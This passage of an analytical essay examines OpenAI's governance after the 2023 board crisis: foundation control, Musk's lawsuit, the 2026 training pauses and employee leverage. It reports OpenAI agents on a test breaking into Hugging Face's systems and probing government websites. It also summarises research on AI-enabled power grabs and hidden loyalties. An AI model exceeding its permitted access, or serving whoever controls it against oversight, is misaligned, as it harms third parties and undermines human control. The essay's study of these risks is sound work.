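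The last of these is weaker than it looks because it requires only notice. The foundation's board can still decide to surrender its Class N shares, and an attorney general who objected would probably have to go to court. The conditions also preserved more powers than they added. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025).

The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. The terms require only two foundation directors, Kolter and one other, to stay off the company's board, and the foundation had until October 2026 to have the second in place. Everyone else can sit on both, so a foundation director deciding whether to replace the company's directors may be judging a board they belong to. California requires directors who sit on both to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance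 officer helps provide it.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition, but California's wording requires a "current" foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025.

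Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023 is an obvious but weak counterexample, because the staff helped reverse it within five days.

### Who can dismiss Altman now

Neither attorney general's terms specify who dismisses the chief executive. In a Delaware corporation the directors normally appoint and remove the officers, so the direct route is a vote by OpenAI Group's board. If that board refused, the foundation's board could replace its members with people who would agree.

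The second route takes more steps than the old board needed in 2023. It might still be quick, because many of the same people sit on both boards. But that overlap also means the route adds little protection, since the foundation is unlikely to overrule the company if the shared directors support Altman.

The number of votes needed to remove Altman is also unclear. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, said the simple-majority rule lasted until October 2025, which implies that it changed with the restructuring. If the new rule requires more than a simple majority, a minority of directors could protect Altman. Microsoft and other shareholders cannot vote him out, because the foundation alone chooses the company's directors. Staff have no formal role in removing him, as in 2023.

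### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit offered another way to remove the chief executive. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, reverse the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

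California law gave Musk three years to bring a claim over a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported that the cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates.

All three dates fall well before Altman's dismissal, so the jury did not need to decide anything about November 2023. The verdict does not establish whether Altman deceived the directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. The jury also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to the nonprofit's original mission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

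Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact. The appeal that International Business Times described in July was in a different case, in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. No later ruling in the main case appears to have changed the outcome.

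The trial made Altman answer questions about the dismissal under oath and in public. It also put the directors' complaints on record, which the old board, the new board and WilmerHale's published summary had not done. But this required a competitor with enormous resources, and the verdict removed the most serious legal threat to Altman's position.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after its agents probed government websites, it paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also delayed the release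 of its latest model.

These were real restraints. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covered. Toner, who has little reason to flatter the company, called the delayed release "a good decision on their part" in an NPR interview (transcript in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

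But a company can hold back without anyone restraining its chief executive. Altman announced the August pause himself, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a detailed account of the pause and the decision to restart, never mentions the foundation's board or its safety committee. Day to day, OpenAI expects its own safety, security and research teams, which ultimately work for Altman, to stop suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

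The committee probably had some role in the release of Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing that summer. According to a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models and had it on Astra. But Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his position.

The committee may have done its work in private. Executives who need its approval may delay a model without waiting for a refusal, and the public would then see only the delay. But OpenAI was trying to convince people that it could control its models, and it would have helped to say that an independent committee had insisted on a pause. OpenAI's silence is mild evidence that the committee did not lead the decision. The clearest test would be a case in which the committee stopped Altman when he wanted to proceed,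 but no such case is publicly known.

The committee's most clearly defined power is to halt the release of a model, which may also come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI. The agreement with California also covers the development of models and gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters, but it does not explicitly give the committee the power to stop a training run.

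Christiano's appointment to the committee is better evidence that oversight has not become a formality. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to study whether AI models might threaten people. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted to avoid being challenged would not have chosen him. He added that outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but his own committee has so far given them very little to verify.

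Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts may differ partly over whether dividing up a team's work counts as disbanding it. For the board, the wording matters less than whether anyone below Altman still has the job of giving it a single assessment of the worst risks.

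David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company fixed safety problems only after they appeared. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reported that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but that the pace of work had made this next to impossible. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. The reasons for the firings are in dispute, but a safety committee should examine episodes like this for itself, because its members depend on such employees to tell them what management does not.

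### What would probably have happened anyway

OpenAI was under pressure to restructure largely because it needed money, which had already led it to create the for-profit arm in 2019. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion in one round, and it had committed $1.15 trillion to long-term infrastructure, Tom's Hardware reported. Any chief executive trying to keep OpenAI among the leading AI developers would have needed investment on roughly this scale. Public benefit corporations are also common in the industry. Anthropic, whose employees never revolted, has been one since its founding.

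OpenAI's need for computing power also changed its relationship with Microsoft. The revolt had made Microsoft look indispensable, but OpenAI soon needed more computers than one supplier could comfortably provide. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of it from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025).

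Competition would have weakened oversight under any board, too. In her NPR interview, Toner said that all the leading companies promise to develop AI responsibly, but that it is hard to trust them when they have "a competitor breathing down their neck". Companies can evidently resist this pressure, though. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported that in September 2026 Altman joined Amodei in calling for slower development, and OpenAI decided to delay its stock market listing.

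The revolt most directly affected who made these decisions. The directors it helped remove had complained that they weren't kept informed, so they would probably have resisted a plan to end the nonprofit's oversight altogether. But if they had won in November 2023, OpenAI might have lost so many researchers and investors that it would never have needed such a plan.

How much power Altman gained from the revolt also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the dismissal had stood, he would have had no power at OpenAI. If the directors had never dismissed him, he might have gained a friendlier board without a revolt, since D'Angelo's and Toner's seats were already in question.

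## Arguments over whether staff checked power or reinforced it

People who agree on nearly every fact about November 2023 still disagree about how to interpret what the staff did. The staff may have overruled four unaccountable directors, removed the only people who could dismiss Altman, served Microsoft's interests, or used a power of their own that they could as easily have used against Altman. These readings overlap, so a person can hold two or three of them at once.

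### Overruling four unaccountable directors

In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that a company, its people "and incidentally the rest of us" were at the mercy of four directors who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. The directors claimed to act for humanity, but nobody outside the boardroom had chosen them. On this reading, the staff at least forced the directors to answer to somebody.

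Later testimony supports the complaint. Altman said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to elaborate, according to Robertson and colleagues. Nadella could not get clear answers from them either, and called the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported. Toner said in her deposition that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files, or asked any investor or customer for a view, according to Robertson and colleagues. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear, which explains why the directors kept them secret before the vote but not why they stayed silent afterward.

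But holding people accountable usually means getting them to explain their decisions, and the staff never got an explanation. Most of the directors' reasons came out later, through Toner's interviews and Musk's lawsuit. The staff also replaced one small, unelected board with another. Landemore and Tasioulas wanted a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity, and were not defending that result. But 747 employees with a financial stake in the company do not obviously have such a claim either.

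### Removing the people who could dismiss Altman

*Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (Anderson, 2024) reported that Toner and McCauley wrote an article for The Economist in May 2024 about how profit incentives shape the behaviour of AI companies. They argued that governments had to regulate the companies because they could not reliably govern themselves. That same week, according to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had for years made it "very difficult" for the board to do its job by withholding information and "in some cases outright lying". If she is right, the staff drove out three directors just as they had started to address the problem. IMD, a Swiss business school, pointed out that all three had a record of worrying about AI's potential harms.

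The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* links Altman's return to "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the erosion of a company's social mission by market pressure. In one version of their argument, a buyer who will run a company with less regard for the public offers its shareholders a premium. Each small shareholder may dislike the result but takes the premium, knowing that one sale will not decide it.

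OpenAI's staff were in a somewhat similar position, since no single signature would decide whether the directors kept their seats. The comparison is loose, though, because an employee's chance to sell shares did not depend on whether they personally signed. By signing, they gained good standing with their colleagues and with Altman.

This reading may blame the staff for a weakness that already existed. The Harvard Law Review's editors thought the episode suggested that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially" from its commitments. The board also survived as an institution and kept its power to dismiss the chief executive. In a reply to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, Taylor and Summers said they did not accept the pair's claims about OpenAI and that their own first step had been to commission an outside review. Their reply would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the full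 findings.

### Doing Microsoft's work for it

Shivon Zilis, the former director, told the court that Nadella's remark about being below, above and around OpenAI meant complete control, which she found "terrifying". Robertson and colleagues also reported that Musk's lawyers were representing her. Less partisan writers have given similar accounts. Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review one another's work, described the reversal of Altman's firing as a move "to thwart his potential departure to Microsoft with key team members".

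The article under review was *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, in which the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons from the crisis. The first was that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives", as Board Agenda (2023) quoted him. He also thought that creative legal structures would struggle to contain the profit motive. OpenAI's founders had given investors no vote on the chief executive, yet one investor still offered to hire the whole staff.

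Fortune reported that on the Monday of the crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for changes to OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad". The settlement gave Microsoft an observer on the board.

But Microsoft's offer mattered only because OpenAI's employees might accept it. If they had been as indifferent to Altman as Sutskever expected, Microsoft would have hired two founders and a few of their friends, and the directors could probably have accepted that. The first resignations also came before the offer. Calling the staff an instrument is therefore too strong. They and Microsoft wanted the same thing that week, and neither could easily have got it alone.

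### A power that could go either way

In *The Real Lessons of OpenAI Are About Talent*, business adviser Ram Charan treats the revolt as being more about skilled labour than about Altman, arguing that companies become more vulnerable as fewer experts produce more of the value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) called the staff's action "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggested it could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions. Neither argument requires employees to side with the chief executive. OpenAI's staff later opposed management over exit agreements, and former staff did so over the company's restructuring.

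The comparison with a union is too generous, because a union normally has elected officers, can hold a secret ballot and still exists when the dispute is over. The signatories of the staff letter had no one authorised to renegotiate their demands, and no organisation that could later press the new board for the results of its investigation.

Employees can use their power to check those in control or to strengthen them, but they don't do each equally often. In May 2025 Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. Employees whose wealth rises with the company's value have a reason to resist anyone who threatens that value. That could be a chief executive who ruins the company's reputation, but it could also be a board that dismisses a successful fundraiser or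 an official who wants to slow the company down.

### Could the board rightly have let OpenAI collapse?

The signatories accused the directors of saying that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Toner acknowledged making the remark and explained it in a Wall Street Journal interview, republished by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*.

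She said an OpenAI lawyer had claimed that the directors had to resign immediately because they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. When the lawyer warned of a collapse, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." She told the newspaper that she had taken the warning as an "intimidation tactic" and had meant that the mission did not by definition require OpenAI to exist. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

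Sutskever testified in his deposition that Toner was answering the executives, who had said that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled her replying that it would be consistent, in words even more direct than his paraphrase. He and Toner differ over whom she was answering, but both may be describing the same meeting, since the newspaper also placed executives in the room. Asked whether he agreed with her, Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the answer would be yes, but that at that point it was "definitely" no.

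Toner's remark is correct as a general statement about a charity. OpenAI's charter says that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first, so OpenAI's survival was clearly not the goal. The lawyer's argument, as Toner reported it, is also too broad, because it would let anyone able to wreck a charity's business dictate to the charity's directors.

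But the directors also had to consider what would replace OpenAI. Many of its researchers would have taken their knowledge to Microsoft, to competitors or to a new company of Altman's, leaving the nonprofit with legal control of very little.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the decision depended on. Suppose the directors scored each outcome for the mission out of 100:

- a new chief executive, with the staff staying: 100;
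- Altman back in charge: 60;
- the staff at Microsoft: 20.

If *p* is the probability that the staff leave, refusing to reinstate Altman has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 100 − 80*p*. This exceeds 60, the value of taking him back, only if *p* is below one half. If concessions from Altman raise the value of his return to 70, *p* has to be below three eighths. But if the directors expected Microsoft to look after the technology at least as well as Altman's OpenAI, an exodus would score at least 60 instead of 20, and they should have held out even if one was nearly certain.

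Toner could therefore believe the company's collapse might be acceptable and still agree to settle once Microsoft's offer had made it more likely. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, defended her in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He saw a real tension between her remark and her later statement that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart, but thought her critics had misunderstood it.

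Her argument is weaker on why the risk was worth taking. She told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had dismissed Altman over a lack of trust, not safety. Endangering a company is easier to justify if the aim is to stop a dangerous model than if it is to remove a chief executive who misinforms his board. She answered that the board had a duty to ensure that OpenAI built AI responsibly, and that dismissing someone it could not trust was consistent with this duty. That is plausible, but the harm is less direct, so the directors needed good evidence and a careful process. They had some of the evidence but rushed the process.

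Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, made the opposite complaint. He wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. He had money at stake, and he assumed that OpenAI's progress was good for humanity, which was part of the dispute. But he was right that the directors had to consider lost benefits as well as avoided harms.

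The directors also sought an alternative to Altman's return or OpenAI's collapse. Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner testified that the directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and having Dario Amodei run OpenAI, and that she thought this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* that she has called Sutskever's version of the merger talks untrue. A merger would have been an attempt to save the organisation's work without Altman, though many employees might have left anyway.

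### Control without the means to carry out a decision

Law professors Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein see the episode as evidence of both the promise and the limits of nonprofit control (*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, 2024). Legal scholars disagree about which matters more.

Tallarita worried that structures like OpenAI's would be too weak to hold back investors and executives, whereas Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, worry that they are too strong. The title refers to the ice-cream maker, whose independent board has fought with its corporate owner. Fried and Reiter object to companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic has a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority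 of investors remove its guardians.

The directors removed Altman but could not keep the company working afterwards. Every board depends on employees being willing to work for a new boss, though most can rely on the owners for support, as the boards of Uber in 2017 and Market Basket in 2025 could. OpenAI's founders had deliberately insulated the board from investors, so no one with money supported it when the staff revolted.

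The directors could still refuse demands, because only they could appoint their successors. That is why Altman accepted a compromise on the new board even though Microsoft and nearly all the staff backed him. Refusing takes much less cooperation than running a company, so the power to refuse survives a revolt better. That power is still limited, because a board with no staff left has little of value to withhold.

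The board therefore had useful control over its own membership, and probably over a merger or a change of legal structure. Its power over who ran OpenAI was closer to a right to open negotiations. That right has some value, but a threat of dismissal restrains a chief executive only if he thinks the dismissal would last, and Altman now has good reason to think it might not.

### Would evidence, or Murati's support, have changed the result?

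Mowshowitz believes that if the directors had given their reasons from the start and otherwise acted competently, the dismissal would have lasted and Murati could have become chief executive. He calls the directors' refusal to explain, and especially Murati's refusal to back them, "fatal".

We can partly test the claim about evidence, because much of that evidence became public in Toner's 2024 interview and at the 2026 trial. No staff campaign to remove Altman appears to have followed either event, which suggests that the facts alone would not have turned most employees against him. But some of the people who minded most had left by then, and thousands of new employees had chosen to join a company he ran. Evidence is also more likely to change people's minds before they publicly take a side.

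Altman would also have answered the charges. He testified that he had never received money from OpenAI's startup fund. According to Robertson and colleagues, he said he had controlled the fund temporarily because he was the only executive without equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. An employee reading the charge and the answer on a Saturday morning might well have sided with him, or decided that the matter was not worth wrecking a company over. Altman would have found it harder to explain what he had said about McCauley, because she could have contradicted him.

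But the directors did not need to persuade everyone, because in the threshold model a modest fall in early signatures can prevent later ones. If about 100 of the first 500 signers had waited to learn more, the letter might have stalled, or it might still have reached 97 per cent a day later.

Murati's support would probably have mattered more. If she had said that the complaints were serious and that she would stay, employees would have kept a leader they knew, the directors would have had no reason to bring in Shear, and the executives would have been divided. Sutskever might also have been less sure that OpenAI would be destroyed. But Brockman and three researchers had already left, and Microsoft was ready to finance Altman whatever Murati did.

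It is also unclear how the directors could have got her support, because she had wanted Altman to manage better, not to leave. They could have asked her before the vote whether she would defend the decision in public, and waited if she said no. They might then have started an investigation, or told Altman what he had to change to keep his job. Sutskever feared that Altman would learn of the discussions and outmanoeuvre them, and either step would have carried that risk.

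At a rough guess, the dismissal might have had a one-in-five chance of lasting if the board had published its evidence, and about an even chance if Murati had also openly supported it.

### Will employees keep this power?

The staff had leverage in 2023 because OpenAI could not replace them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could end this kind of dependence on staff. People who seize or abuse power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work and will obey whoever controls them, a leader needs far fewer willing people. The paper applies this to the heads of AI companies as well as to heads of state. If AI systems do most of a company's research, its chief executive is less vulnerable to staff resigning, and fewer employees can see what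 the company is doing.

Automation would weaken employees' threat to leave, because the company would lose less if they left and other employers would have less reason to hire them. Microsoft was ready to pay so much for OpenAI's team only because it could not get the same work elsewhere. A company with AI systems that could do this research might not make such an offer, and without an offer the employees' threat would be harder to believe.

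The companies' own figures suggest that this change has begun. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, said its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

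The companies reported all these figures themselves, and they benefit from making their models look capable. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. More importantly, none of the figures measures how much a company depends on its staff. Even if a model writes 80 per cent of the code, someone still has to decide what to build and notice when it is wrong. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. A better measure would be how long a company could keep improving its models after a walkout, but no company has published an estimate.

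Employees may therefore keep their leverage for longer than one would expect from the percentages. Suppose a research project has ten equal steps and AI can do nine of them. A walkout reduces output by a tenth if the project can go ahead without the tenth step, but stops the whole project if it cannot. In the second case, the people who do that step have as much leverage as the whole staff once had. They would be easier to organise than 770 people, but also easier to pay off. Their leverage could disappear quite suddenly when AI learned that step.

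OpenAI's staff also grew nearly sixfold between November 2023 and March 2026, so automation had not yet made employees unnecessary. But individual employees could still be easy to replace, and a larger workforce is harder to unite behind one demand.

Employees have some power that does not depend on their labour. Even if AI writes all the code, a person who sees wrongdoing can tell a regulator, a court or a journalist, but they have to be close enough to the work to see it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and to let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. AI workers could then restrain a leader somewhat as human workers do now, as long as the leader does not control the training and the checks.

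If employees' leverage is going to shrink, they have a reason to use it soon and to ask for protections that would still work after it is gone. Examples include a legal right to report risks to a regulator and regular outside audits of how a company uses its most capable models.
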